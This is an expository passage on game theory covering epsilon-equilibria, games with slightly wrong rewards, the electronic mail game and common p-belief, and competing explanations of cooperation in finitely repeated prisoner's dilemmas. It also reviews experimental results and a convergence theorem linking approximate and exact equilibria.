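Mailath and colleagues also consider players who do not calculate at all. Selection might replace less successful strategies with more successful ones but be too noisy or slow to remove the last small inefficiencies. This is a better reason for a tolerance, but it favors measuring the tolerance before play (ex ante). Selection acts on a strategy's payoff over the whole game, so a strategy that makes a large mistake once in a thousand games can survive for a long time. Whether training by reward resembles this process depends on how the developer assigns the reward.

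Alternatively, players might miscalculate payoffs slightly and then choose what looks best. Mailath and colleagues doubt that such players could also carry out flawless backward induction. But the tolerance could instead represent small errors made by the person who wrote down the game.

### Equilibria of a game with slightly wrong rewards

An analyst rarely knows the payoffs exactly. Suppose a model gives a player 0 for going left and 0.01 for going right, but the real payoffs are the other way round. The model's only equilibrium is to go right, so an analyst who considers only exact equilibria will miss the real one, which is to go left, even though no payoff is wrong by more than 0.01. She will include it if she accepts every choice whose payoff in the model is within 0.01 of the best.

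Mailath and colleagues prove a general version for games with many decisions. Suppose two games differ only in the rewards players receive in each period, and no reward differs by more than η. Let D be the largest total weight that the remaining periods can have at any decision. Without discounting, D is the number of rounds. In an infinite game with a constant discount factor δ, D is 1/(1 − δ), which is 100 when δ is 0.99.

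Their result has two parts:

1. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the changed game is a contemporaneous epsilon-equilibrium of the original game, at a tolerance of 2ηD.
2. Every pure contemporaneous epsilon-equilibrium of the original game is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of some game whose rewards differ by at most ε/2.

The first part extends the argument about estimated payoffs to every decision. From any history onward, the total payoff of a plan differs between the two games by at most ηD, so a player can gain at most 2ηD by switching plans in the original game.

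The second part requires constructing the changed game. The construction starts with the last decisions and raises the reward for each prescribed action by exactly what the player could gain by acting differently. It then moves back one step, recalculates the gains with these increases included, and repeats the adjustment there. No increase needs to exceed ε, because no player could gain more than that at any point. Every prescribed action is now optimal. Finally, subtracting ε/2 from all rewards affects no choice and leaves each reward within ε/2 of its original value. An infinite game has no last decisions, so Mailath and colleagues carry out the construction for longer and longer finite stretches and take a limit.

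By this result, some rewards in the dilemma would have to change by 1 for players to cooperate to the end, because the trigger strategies need a contemporaneous tolerance of 2. In the last round, mutual cooperation would have to give 4 instead of 3, and defecting against a cooperator 4 instead of 5. An error of 1 is not small in a game whose payoffs run from 0 to 5.

The second part needs the restriction to pure profiles, because a player who mixes can use a bad action rarely and still stay within the tolerance. If that action always earns 1 point less than another, changing the rewards by 0.005 cannot make it worth using.

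The 2002 version of the paper omits the factor D. In it, Mailath and colleagues state that a pure profile is a contemporaneous epsilon-equilibrium if and only if it is subgame-perfect in some game whose payoffs differ by at most ε/2. In the 2003 version, they add D to the first part and warn that the two parts no longer form an "if and only if" because their tolerances differ. The 2003 abstract describes the game only as having "nearly the same payoffs". The exact correspondence holds again if one measures the distance between two games by the total discounted payoff of each plan instead of by single rewards.

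The correction matters in long games. Suppose the rewards in the 1,000-round dilemma are slightly wrong in a way that depends on past play. In round 801 and every later round, both players receive 0.005 too much if nobody has defected through round 801, and 0.005 too little if somebody has. A player who defects in round 801 gains 2 points under the true payoffs but loses 0.01 in each of the last 200 rounds, which adds up to 2. Cooperating for 801 rounds and then defecting for 199 is therefore an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with the wrong rewards.

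No single reward in this game is off by more than 0.005. By the 2002 statement, the players would be within 0.01 of their best payoff at every decision in the true game, but in round 801 each of them forgoes 2 points. A tolerance of 0.01 on the average over the remaining rounds allows the same profile, because in both cases small amounts per round add up over those rounds.

Errors that depend only on the current round cannot do this. If every entry in the payoff table is wrong by 0.005 in every round, defecting still yields at least 0.99 more than cooperating, and backward induction works as before. The small errors in the example are powerful because they repeatedly reward or punish an earlier action. A judge makes errors of this kind by marking a debater slightly down in every exchange for something said at the start. Checking that each mark is nearly right would not reveal how many points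 the debater loses in total for the early statement.

### The electronic mail game

A loss can also count for little because it is unlikely. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 game, in which two players exchange electronic messages that sometimes get lost. *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) presents it as a story about two generals.

The generals camp on two hills above an enemy. If the enemy is unprepared and both attack, each general gets 1. A general who attacks when the enemy is prepared, or who attacks alone, gets −M, where M is large. A general who stays put gets 0. Only the first general learns whether the enemy is prepared. If it isn't, he sends a messenger to the second general, who sends back a confirmation. The first general then confirms that he received it, and so on until a messenger gets lost.

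Suppose M is 10, the enemy is prepared with probability 0.1, and each messenger gets lost with probability 0.001. Under the sensible plan, the first general attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and the second attacks if he has received at least one message.

| What happens | Probability | First general | Second general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy prepared, no message sent | 0.1 | Stays | Stays |
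| Enemy unprepared, first message lost | 0.0009 | Attacks | Stays |
| Enemy unprepared, first message arrives | 0.8991 | Attacks | Attacks |

The generals attack together in 99.9 percent of the cases in which they should. The first general's expected payoff is 0.8901 and the second's is 0.8991. No plan in which either general ever attacks is an exact equilibrium, including this one.

The second general certainly stays if no message arrives, because there is then a 99 percent chance that the enemy is prepared. If the first general has sent a message and heard nothing back, either his message or the confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that his message got lost, because the confirmation could only get lost if the message had arrived. He therefore thinks it slightly more likely than not that the second general will stay. Attacking would give him about −4.5 on average, so he stays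 too.

If the second general has received one message but no reply to his confirmation, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that the confirmation got lost, in which case the first general will stay. So he stays as well. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. Neither general attacks, even when both know that the enemy is unprepared, know that the other knows it, and so on through many levels.

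Under the sensible plan, the only mistake is that the first general attacks when he receives no confirmation. He loses about 4.5 by attacking instead of staying, but this happens with probability only 0.0018, so the expected loss before play starts is 0.0081. The plan is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium at an ex ante tolerance of 0.01, which is less than a thousandth of the range of payoffs. If the tolerance instead applies once each general knows which messages he has received, a pure plan that includes any attack requires a tolerance of about 4.5.

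More reliable messengers widen the gap between the two measures. If a messenger gets lost only once in 10,000 trips, the required ex ante tolerance falls to about 0.0008. The unconfirmed general's loss remains about 4.5, because he still has to guess which of two equally reliable messengers failed. With perfect messengers he would never be in this position, and attacking together would be an exact equilibrium.

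In the repeated dilemma, discounting or averaging gives a decision less weight because it comes late. In the generals' game, a decision's weight is the probability that it arises. Multiplying the unconfirmed general's loss by that probability gives the ex ante figure, just as multiplying the last-round gain by δᵗ does in the discounted dilemma.

### Common belief and the harm done by confirmations

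Despite the unraveling, people can sometimes coordinate over an unreliable channel. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a concept that shows when they can, called common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone thinks it has a probability of at least p, everyone thinks with a probability of at least p that everyone thinks so, and so on without end. With p equal to 1, this is in effect common knowledge.

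According to Morris and Shin, if every player would strictly lose by switching from a profile when the payoffs are common knowledge, that profile remains an equilibrium when the payoffs are only common p-belief, as long as p is close enough to 1. Oyama (2015), in the lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, gives a version for the whole game. If the payoffs are very likely to be common p-belief for such a p, some exact equilibrium uses the original actions with high probability.

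A general should attack if he believes there is at least a 10/11 probability that the other will attack. The confirmations prevent the enemy's lack of preparation from ever becoming common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more, because each additional level of belief requires one more message to arrive, and some message always fails to arrive.

Morris and Shin then let the first general send one message and forbid all replies. When the message arrives, the enemy's lack of preparation is common 0.999-belief. The first general never learns whether it arrived, but he is 99.9 percent sure that it did, and attacking gives him an expected payoff of 0.989. The sensible plan is now an exact equilibrium. The generals do better with less communication because the first general no longer learns anything from silence. When he expects a confirmation, its absence raises his doubt from 0.1 percent to 50 percent.

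The conflict of interest between the generals matters too. Under the original payoffs, an unconfirmed general who stays behind is safe even if the other attacks alone. The sensible plan needs the ex ante tolerance only because he can protect himself this way at the other's expense. Morris and Shin also consider a version in which both generals lose 10 whenever only one attacks. With the confirmations restored, the unconfirmed general still expects about −4.5 if he attacks, but now he expects −5 if he stays. He therefore attacks, and the sensible plan is again an exact equilibrium.

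### Perturbed games in general

Jackson, Rodríguez and Tan (2012), in *Epsilon-equilibria of perturbed games*, show that when a sequence of slightly changed games approaches an original game, the changed games have ex ante epsilon-equilibria that approach any given equilibrium of the original. This holds even if players have private information. The generals' game is an example. The original game has perfect messengers, the given equilibrium is the attack, and the sensible plan is the approximation to it as messengers get lost less and less often.

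Game theorists often choose among a game's equilibria by changing the game slightly and seeing which ones survive. With perfect messengers, both players attacking and both staying are equilibria. A minute chance of losing a message leaves only staying, so the method would predict staying. Jackson and colleagues conclude that such arguments are not robust, because the discarded equilibria return as soon as players respond slightly less than optimally.

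A blog post about their result, *Can we use epsilon equilibrium as a refinement tool?*, goes further, concluding that epsilon-equilibrium can never rule out any equilibrium. That is too strong if players judge their losses after learning their private information. For this interim tolerance, Jackson and colleagues also need the players' beliefs in the changed games to converge strongly enough to those in the original. This condition fails for a general who has received no confirmation, because he puts the chance that his message got lost at about one half, however reliable the messengers become. The argument against attacking therefore still holds under a small interim tolerance. The post also notes that if a sequence of epsilon-equilibria converges to some profile of the original game as the tolerance disappears, that profile is an exact equilibrium. So small tolerances can bring back equilibria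 that a perturbation removed, but they add no new ones in the limit.

Some definitions fall between the ex ante and interim extremes. Myerson and Reny, in an early version of *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games*, study games with infinitely many possible actions and signals. They require a player's expected payoff, given what she has observed, to be within the tolerance of the best she could get by deviating. This applies to everything she might observe with positive probability, except for a set of uniformly unlikely signals. A rare decision therefore counts in full or, if it is rare enough, not at all, instead of being weighted by its probability. The unconfirmed general, who loses 4.5 with probability 0.0018, meets the requirement only if the exempt set is large enough to include him.

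## Rival explanations of cooperation and the experiments that test them

In the 200-round dilemma, an average tolerance of 0.01 allows cooperation in every round, while a tolerance just below 0.005 allows none in pure strategies. The definition of an epsilon-equilibrium doesn't specify which tolerance describes a real player. An economist can always explain cooperation by choosing a large enough tolerance, and defection requires no tolerance at all, so the concept fits either result after the fact. It also doesn't explain why a player would pass up an obvious gain in round 200.

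Other game theorists have therefore kept exact equilibrium and changed what the players know about each other, how much they can remember, or what they can commit to.

### What waiting can cost

In most rounds, a player doesn't know what she could gain by defecting, because that depends on when her partner plans to defect. *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012) draws on a 1986 paper by Radner to show why this matters.

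Suppose a player in the 200-round game cooperates until her partner defects. She would have done better to defect one round before him, earning 5 instead of 3 in that round and 1 instead of 0 in the next. By waiting, she loses 3 points whether he first defects in round 2 or in round 200, and only 2 if he never defects. She can lose far more by defecting too early. She gives up 2 points for each round of cooperation she cuts short, so stopping 100 rounds too soon loses her 200.

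A player who doesn't know her partner's plan therefore risks at most 3 points by waiting until the end, but hundreds by not waiting, so waiting is nearly a dominant strategy. This gives her a reason to accept up to 3 points less than the best payoff in total, or 0.015 per round. It doesn't explain cooperation in round 200, where defecting earns more whatever the partner does, or show that real players would accept a loss of 0.015 per round.

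### A partner who may be committed to reciprocity

The best-known alternative comes from *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). Its players maximize their payoffs exactly but are unsure about each other's options, motivation or behavior. In the usual example, there is a small chance that a player copies the other's previous move.

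The argument is easiest to follow if the committed player uses the trigger strategy instead. Suppose each player thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other is committed to that strategy, nobody has defected yet, and n rounds are left.

A player who defects now reveals that she is not committed. A committed partner will then defect for the rest of the game, and so will an uncommitted one, by the same last-round argument that rules out cooperation in the ordinary game. The defector earns at most 5 now and 1 in each later round, or n + 4 in total.

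If she follows the trigger strategy instead, she earns 3n against a committed partner. Against an uncommitted one she earns at least n − 1, since the worst he can do is defect at once. Her expected total is at least

0.05 × 3n + 0.95 × (n − 1) = 1.1n − 0.95.

This exceeds n + 4 whenever at least 50 rounds are left. The chance that the partner is committed never falls while he keeps cooperating, so the calculation applies in every such round. The players therefore cooperate for at least the first 151 rounds of a 200-round game and the first 951 rounds of a 1,000-round game. Uncommitted players cooperate to avoid revealing that they are uncommitted, and they stop some time near the end.

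This account makes a stronger prediction than epsilon-equilibrium. Defection in every round is an epsilon-equilibrium at any tolerance, but under this account it is not an equilibrium if the game is long enough. The account also implies that cooperation depends on what players believe about each other. If they learned that nobody was committed, they would defect from the start, whereas learning this would not change a tolerance for small losses.

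However, the prediction depends on what kind of commitment the players consider possible. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that small doubts of the right kind can support almost any payoffs the folk theorem allows, if the game is long and the players are patient. An analyst who can choose the doubt therefore has about as much freedom as one who can choose the tolerance.

### Players who cannot count the rounds

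Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, keeps exact maximization and complete information but limits the complexity of strategies. One can measure complexity by imagining that a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states plays for each player. The machine's current state determines its action, and the other player's action determines its next state.

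A machine that plays a trigger strategy needs two states, one for cooperating and one for punishing. A machine that cooperates for 199 rounds and then defects in round 200 needs 200 states. Against a partner who always cooperates, it receives the same input every round, so it can count rounds only by entering a new state each time.

Suppose neither machine can have more than 199 states. Against a trigger strategy, a machine then either first defects by round 199 or never defects. A first defection that early gains nothing, so two trigger strategies are an exact equilibrium.

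The limit can also be much higher than the number of rounds. According to Neyman's later *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, the result holds as long as the limit on at least one of the machines grows more slowly than exponentially with the length of the game. Such machines have enough states to count to the end, but the players can use up those states, for example by starting with a complicated sequence of moves that each must reproduce to avoid punishment.

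In the simple case, cooperation should continue through the last round, because neither player can plan for that round. A visible round counter should destroy cooperation, because players would no longer need to keep count themselves. If players instead have a tolerance, the counter should make no difference.

### Commitment in the last round

Chou and Geanakoplos (1985), in *On Finitely Repeated Games and Pseudo-Nash Equilibria*, let players do anything in the last period but require all earlier play to be optimal. One justification for this exception is that players can commit to their last move in advance, and the two economists titled a later paper *The Power of Commitment* (1988).

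Suppose both players in the 200-round dilemma commit to cooperating in round 200 if nobody has defected and to defecting otherwise. Losing cooperation in round 200 would outweigh the gain from any earlier defection, so commitment in that one round supports cooperation in all 200.

Committed players act exactly as players do under trigger strategies with a tolerance of 0.01, but they leave the last 2 points unclaimed for a different reason. They are unable to take the points, even though they may want them very much, whereas players with a tolerance don't mind losing them. If commitment explains the cooperation, players should cooperate even when the last-round gain is large, and cooperation should collapse if they can change their minds.

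In a 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna derive the folk theorems for epsilon-equilibria and for incomplete information from a single central result. Because the explanations are mathematically similar, the best way to distinguish them is to look at how people play at the end of the game and when its conditions change.

| Explanation | Can players defect throughout? | What happens in the last round? | What would stop cooperation? |
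|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance on the whole-game average | Yes | Either action, if the gain is small enough | A larger gain relative to the whole game |
| Possible commitment to reciprocity | Not in a long game | Only committed players cooperate | Knowing that nobody is committed |
| Limited memory | Yes | Cooperation continues | A round counter |
| Commitment in the last round | Yes | Cooperation continues | Freedom to change one's mind |

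### Four dilemmas with a known last round

In 1950, Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two economists play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times. John Nash pointed out that only defection was an equilibrium, but Friedman and Oprea report that he expected players to come close to the trigger strategy, "with a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

Later experiments found plenty of cooperation, but their results differed on whether it declined as people gained experience. To settle this, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one with 212 students in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017).

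In the new experiment, each player earned 51 points per round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the easy version, a lone defector earned 63 and a lone cooperator 22. In the difficult version, they earned 87 and 5. A match with one partner lasted four or eight rounds, and everyone knew the length. Each student played only one of the four combinations of version and match length, in 20 or 30 matches with randomly chosen partners.

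The table shows how often students cooperated from the sixteenth match onward. The second column gives the average tolerance that trigger strategies would need, which is the gain from defecting alone in the last round divided by the number of rounds.

| Game | Tolerance needed | Belief needed | Cooperation in round 1 | In the last round | In all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 1.5 | 19% | 88% | 3% | 55% |
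| Easy, 4 rounds | 3 | 41% | 45% | 4% | 21% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 4.5 | 41% | 57% | 4% | 33% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 9 | 100% | 20% | 3% | 9% |

Exact equilibrium predicts zero in the last three columns. The students were very far from that prediction in round 1 and close to it in the last round.

The tolerance needed is lowest in the game where students cooperated most and highest in the game where they cooperated least. The two games in between do not fit this pattern. Students cooperated at least as often in the difficult eight-round game as in the easy four-round game, even though the eight-round game needs a higher tolerance.

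The "belief needed," a measure that Embrey and colleagues adapted from research on infinitely repeated games, works better. Suppose a player considers only two strategies, the trigger strategy and permanent defection, and assumes that her partner will use one of them. In the easy eight-round game, the trigger strategy earns 72 points more than permanent defection against a trigger player and 17 points less against a permanent defector. It is the better choice if she believes the probability that her partner is a trigger player is above 17/89, or about 19 percent. In the difficult four-round game, the trigger strategy earns no more than permanent defection even against another trigger player, so no belief makes it strictly better.

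Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that cooperating in either of the two middle games would require the same belief about the other player. Over the whole experiment, round-one cooperation did not differ significantly between these games, although the difficult one was twice as long. This result counts against the explanation, held by many researchers, that people cooperate more in long games because they find it hard to reason backward through so many rounds. That explanation predicts more initial cooperation in the difficult game. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation because it increases what the players can earn together, while the risk of being the lone cooperator stays the same.

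### Cooperation that unravels slowly

After some experience, almost no students in the easy game tolerated the loss from cooperating in the last round, which was 12 or 17 points, worth between 4 and 8 cents. The same students had given up an average gain of only a few points per round, if any, by cooperating earlier, when they could not be sure what their partners would do. This fits the argument about the cost of waiting better than it fits a general indifference to small sums.

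It also counts against the explanations that predict cooperation to the end. The students had no way to commit to their last move, and they had little trouble keeping track of eight rounds. Commitment or limited memory may still matter elsewhere, but neither explains cooperation in this experiment.

Over time, more students adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. A student with such a strategy cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for the rest of the match. This description fit 60 percent of play in the first match and 85 percent in the last. In the earlier experiments, the share rose from 52 to 79 percent.

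Experience has two opposing effects on cooperation, which explains why earlier researchers disagreed. Beginners often defect early, return to cooperation and defect again. As they learn to use threshold strategies, they cooperate more in the early rounds. But once players use these strategies, each does best to defect just before the partner does, so cooperation also ends earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down came about one round earlier for every ten matches played.

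Backward induction therefore did work, but slowly. To see where it would lead, Embrey and colleagues estimated a separate learning model for each student and simulated up to 1,000 matches. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in round 1 could stay above 80 percent even after long experience, though it was still declining. In the other three games, overall cooperation soon fell below 10 percent.

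The simulations also show that many strategies earned nearly the same in the easy eight-round game. Against the other students, the best plan was at first to defect in round 7 or 8, and by the last match to defect in round 5 or 6. Some of the most popular strategies were not the best, but the expected loss from using them was small. Students therefore played far from exact equilibrium while losing little, as the theory of epsilon-equilibrium allows.

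In the difficult eight-round game, always defecting was the best strategy at both the beginning and the end of the session. More than half of the students still cooperated in round 1, but the simulations suggest that this cooperation would not have lasted. When Embrey and colleagues put the simulated players from the easy game into the difficult one, cooperation fell below 10 percent in fewer than 50 matches. The payoffs, rather than differences between the two groups of students, seem to have determined how fast cooperation unraveled.

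These slow changes suggest that the students didn't have a fixed tolerance. They kept moving toward better strategies, but more slowly where there was less to gain. An epsilon-equilibrium describes such a population well for a while, even if nobody in it is content with a small loss.

### A dilemma in nearly continuous time

Friedman and Oprea varied how quickly players could react, partly because they were interested in airline pricing. In the early 1990s, a computerized system let airlines change their fares and monitor their rivals' fares almost at once. According to the US Department of Justice, the airlines used it to keep prices high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

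In the experiment, pairs of students played for 60 seconds and then changed partners. In the continuous version, they could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each saw the other's switches almost immediately. Their screens also showed the time remaining. Another version divided the minute into eight equal periods, and players saw each other's choice only at the end of each period. In a one-shot version, they saw it only at the end of the minute. The possible earnings were the same in all three versions, with 10 points for a full minute of mutual cooperation and 5 cents paid per point.

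After the first 12 matches, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 89 percent in continuous time, 25 percent with eight periods, and zero in the one-shot game. In continuous time, players typically began to cooperate within a few seconds and stopped less than three seconds before the end. They were also more forgiving than a trigger strategy. When a player defected before the last ten seconds, the pair returned to mutual cooperation in 85 percent of cases.

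Exact equilibrium can explain the continuous-time result. Backward induction requires a next-to-last decision, but in continuous time no moment is next to last. Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe showed in 1989 that full cooperation is the only equilibrium outcome in games like this one once certain inferior strategies are removed. This argument does not apply to the game with eight periods, and exact equilibrium again predicts only defection there.

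Friedman and Oprea explain both results with a particular class of epsilon-equilibria. They assume that both players begin by cooperating and that each plans to defect at a set time, unless the other defects first. Let a be the payoff of a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing, b the payoff from mutual defection, and τ the time needed to react, as a fraction of the minute.

Compare a player who defects at time s with one who waits for her partner to defect at a later time u. The early defector loses (10 − b) × (u − s), because mutual defection replaces mutual cooperation during that interval. She gains aτ, because she is briefly the lone defector instead of later being the lone cooperator. If the planned times are spread evenly between some earliest time and the end of the minute, the partner's time is on average halfway through that interval. At the earliest time, the gain and loss must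 balance, so the interval has length 2aτ/(10 − b). Mutual cooperation ends as soon as either player defects, and the median time at which this happens is

1 − √2 × aτ/(10 − b).

For continuous time, Friedman and Oprea set τ at 0.01 because players typically took about 0.6 seconds to respond to a defection. With eight periods, τ is 1/8.

| Payoffs a and b | Continuous: predicted | Continuous: observed | Eight periods: predicted | Eight periods: observed |
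|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 and 4 | 96.7% | 93.1% | 58.8% | 75.0% |
| 18 and 4 | 95.8% | 89.0% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| 14 and 8 | 90.1% | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 and 8 | 87.3% | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |

Friedman and Oprea already had these results when they developed the formula, so they tested it in new sessions. They used the payoffs 18 and 4 and divided the minute into 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 or 60 periods. The formula predicts no cooperation with 2 or 4 periods, 47 percent with 8, 72 percent with 15, 86 percent with 30 and 93 percent with 60. Cooperation never became established with 2 or 4 periods. With more periods it rose almost as predicted, and with 60 it was close to the rate in continuous time.

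This is the most direct experimental support for an epsilon-equilibrium explanation of cooperation. Its implications for the tolerance are less clear, because the formula doesn't contain one. For waiting until the end to be acceptable against any partner, the tolerance must be at least (a + b − 10)τ. With payoffs of 14 and 4, that is 0.08 points in continuous time and 1 point with eight periods. The model in effect lets the tolerance grow with the reaction time, as Friedman and Oprea acknowledge.

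With eight periods, trigger strategies need an average tolerance of 0.5 points both in the game with payoffs of 14 and 4 and in the game with payoffs of 14 and 8. Yet the median rate of cooperation was 75 percent in the first game and zero in the second. Epsilon-equilibrium with a fixed tolerance allows both results, but it can't explain the difference. Mutual defection earns 8 points in the second game instead of 4, so players there have little to lose by defecting too early. As in the experiment by Embrey and colleagues, people seem to have weighed what they could earn together against the risk that their partner would defect first.

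Friedman and Oprea acknowledge that the model covers only one class of epsilon-equilibria, and they give mainly empirical reasons for choosing it. Other equilibria of the same game would lead to different predictions.

The continuous sessions do give a rough idea of the losses that people will accept. In almost half of the observations, neither player broke off mutual cooperation once it had begun. Defecting just before the end, when the partner no longer had time to respond, would have gained a player only 0.2 to 0.4 cents. The players may not have cared about such a small sum, or they may have found it hard to time the move. The students in the easy game described earlier almost always took a last-round gain of at least 4 cents.

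### How much players lose

One can measure how far people fall short of their best responses instead of assuming a tolerance. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games*, Fudenberg and Levine (1997) did this for three experiments. With stakes between $2 and $30, players lost an average of only $0.03 to $0.64 by not responding optimally to how their opponents actually played.

In one of the three experiments, losses this small were compatible with only a narrow range of outcomes, so a researcher who knew the losses could have predicted roughly how people would behave. The small losses did not narrow the range this much in the other two.

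Fudenberg and Levine also point out that players may lack the information needed to do better. In a game with several moves, a player who rarely or never tries an action learns little about how opponents would respond to it. An action can therefore be best given everything a player has seen, even though another would earn more. Measured losses don't distinguish such a player from one who knows about the better option and ignores it.

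### Do players cooperate to build a reputation?

In the experiments described so far, people cooperated early and defected late. The reputation model of Kreps and colleagues also predicts this pattern if players suspect that some partners are committed to reciprocity. The effects of the payoffs don't distinguish the two explanations either because, as Friedman and Oprea note, the reputation model also implies that cooperation falls when a lone defector or two mutual defectors earn more.

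Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model more directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and reported that it predicted behavior well. In the part of their data that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, 14 people played 20 matches of ten rounds each. Cooperation in the first round rose from 36 to 86 percent over the session, while cooperation in the last round fell from 14 percent to zero.

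In 1996, Russell Cooper and colleagues reached a conclusion less favorable to the reputation model. According to Friedman and Oprea, Cooper's group found that cooperation declined fairly steadily over a match, whereas the simplest version of the model predicts an abrupt collapse. Some people also cooperated in the last round, when a reputation is no longer worth anything. Altruism could explain the last-round cooperation, but Cooper and colleagues did not think it explained the whole pattern.

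A 2015 experiment by Caleb Cox and colleagues varied what players knew about each other. In each round one player moved first and the other responded. Some first movers saw how their partner had behaved in an earlier repeated dilemma, which should have left less doubt about what kind of player they faced. Embrey and colleagues report in an appendix that cooperation rose, whereas it should have fallen if it depended on that doubt. Cox and colleagues proposed that people decide how long to reciprocate based on a rough guess about their partner, without working out how the partner will reason about them.

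This is evidence against the standard reputation model, but it doesn't show that people have a tolerance, because a player who learns that her partner has usually cooperated also has more reason to expect him to cooperate now.

Embrey and colleagues got a similarly mixed result from their learning model. When they removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, cooperation unraveled only somewhat faster. They conclude that reputation may play some part, and that the importance of the payoffs supports an explanation based on approximate best responses.

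Some people do seem to be truly committed to reciprocity. In a 2017 experiment, Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round matches over 20 weekdays. As in shorter experiments, the first defection initially came earlier as people played more matches, but cooperation had mostly stabilized by the end of the first week. About 40 percent never defected before their partner did, even when this cost them a significant amount.

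A small tolerance can't explain those participants' behavior, because their losses were not small, and it may not be needed to explain the others'. If so many partners will cooperate for as long as one cooperates with them, cooperating in the early rounds can be the best strategy even for a player who takes every gain she can. So we can't tell from early cooperation whether a player is willing to accept less than the best payoff. Her behavior near the end is more informative, and most people in these experiments defected at that stage.

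## When near-optimal play must be close to exact play

In the easy eight-round dilemma of the previous section, students lost little by playing far from exact equilibrium. In any finite game, if the tolerance is small enough, every approximate equilibrium is close to some exact equilibrium. But how small it must be depends on the game, and it can be far too small for any real player or training process to meet.

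### The convergence theorem

The distance between two strategies is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If a player should always play Right but plays Left one time in twenty, her strategy is 0.05 away from the correct one. The distance between two profiles is the largest distance between any one player's strategies in the two profiles.

The theorem applies to each finite game separately. For any distance d above zero, there is a tolerance ε above zero such that every ε-equilibrium of the game lies within d of some exact equilibrium.

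To prove the claim, suppose it fails for some distance d. Then for each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the game has an approximate equilibrium that is more than d away from every exact one. A profile in a finite game is a finite list of probabilities, so this sequence of approximate equilibria has a subsequence that converges to some profile. Expected payoffs change continuously with the probabilities, so the most that a player can gain by switching strategies does too. Along the subsequence, that gain is at most the tolerance, which shrinks to zero, so no player can gain by switching at the limit, and the limit is an exact equilibrium. But the profiles in the subsequence come arbitrarily close to the limit, which contradicts their being more than d away from every exact equilibrium.

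The proof gives no bound on how small ε must be. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, note that this kind of argument is nonconstructive, because it shows that a convergent subsequence exists without giving a way to find it.

In a small game, one can calculate the tolerance directly. In the two-by-two table of the first section, (Down, Right) is the only exact equilibrium. Suppose the column player always plays Left and the row player plays Up one time in six. Playing Down instead of Up would earn the row player 1 more each time, an average gain of 1/6. The column player earns 16.5 on average and would earn 16.67 by switching to Right, also a gain of 1/6. These strategies therefore form an epsilon-equilibrium at a tolerance of 1/6, even though the column player's strategy is as far as possible from the one in the exact equilibrium.

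At any tolerance below 1/6, both players must stay within 0.02 of the exact equilibrium. Reducing the tolerance from 0.17 to 0.16 cuts the largest possible distance from 1 to less than 0.02.

The opposite implication, that play near an exact equilibrium is nearly optimal, holds with the same constant for every two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. In *On Nash-Equilibria of Approximation-Stable Games*, Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues (2010) show that any profile within distance d of an exact equilibrium in such a game is an epsilon-equilibrium with epsilon equal to 3d.

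### One tolerance for each game or one for all games

The convergence theorem lets us choose the tolerance after we have seen the game. A stronger claim would let us choose it beforehand:

- **What the theorem proves:** for every game and every distance d, some tolerance keeps all approximate equilibria of that game within d of an exact one.
- **The stronger claim:** for every distance d, some tolerance keeps all approximate equilibria of every game within d of an exact one.

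The stronger claim is false, even if all payoffs lie in the same range. In the repeated dilemma, an average tolerance of 0.01 rules out cooperation in pure profiles when the game has fewer than 100 rounds, but not when it has 200 or more. A smaller tolerance only increases the number of rounds needed for cooperation, so no positive tolerance rules it out at every length.

If players can randomize, the tolerance that rules out cooperation shrinks much faster. An example is the following plan, with payoffs now counted as totals. The row player cooperates in round 1. If she does, the column player cooperates in round 2 with probability 1/4. If he does, she cooperates in round 3 with probability 1/4, and they keep taking turns this way until the end. The player whose turn it isn't defects, and once a player defects on their own turn, both defect in every later round.

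Cooperating on one's turn loses 1 point, because the other player is defecting. But it raises the expected payoff in the next round from 1 to 2, since the other player then cooperates a quarter of the time and a lone defector gets 5. The loss and gain cancel, so nobody can improve on the plan until the last round, when a player may cooperate with no chance of a reward. This loses 1 point, but happens with probability only (1/4)ᵀ⁻¹. In a ten-round game, a total tolerance of four millionths is enough to let the row player cooperate with certainty in round 1, which she never does in any exact equilibrium.

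One can also calculate a tolerance small enough to prevent this. A player who cooperates in the last round with probability p loses at least p, so p can't exceed the total tolerance. A player who cooperates one round earlier could instead defect in both rounds. She would gain at least 1 whenever she would have cooperated, and lose at most the 4 extra points that a cooperative partner might have given her in the last round. Her probability of cooperating in the second-to-last round is therefore at most five times the total tolerance, and the limit is multiplied by five for each earlier round.

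| Rounds | Total tolerance that allows certain cooperation in round 1 | Total tolerance that limits each player's cooperation to 1% in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.000016 |
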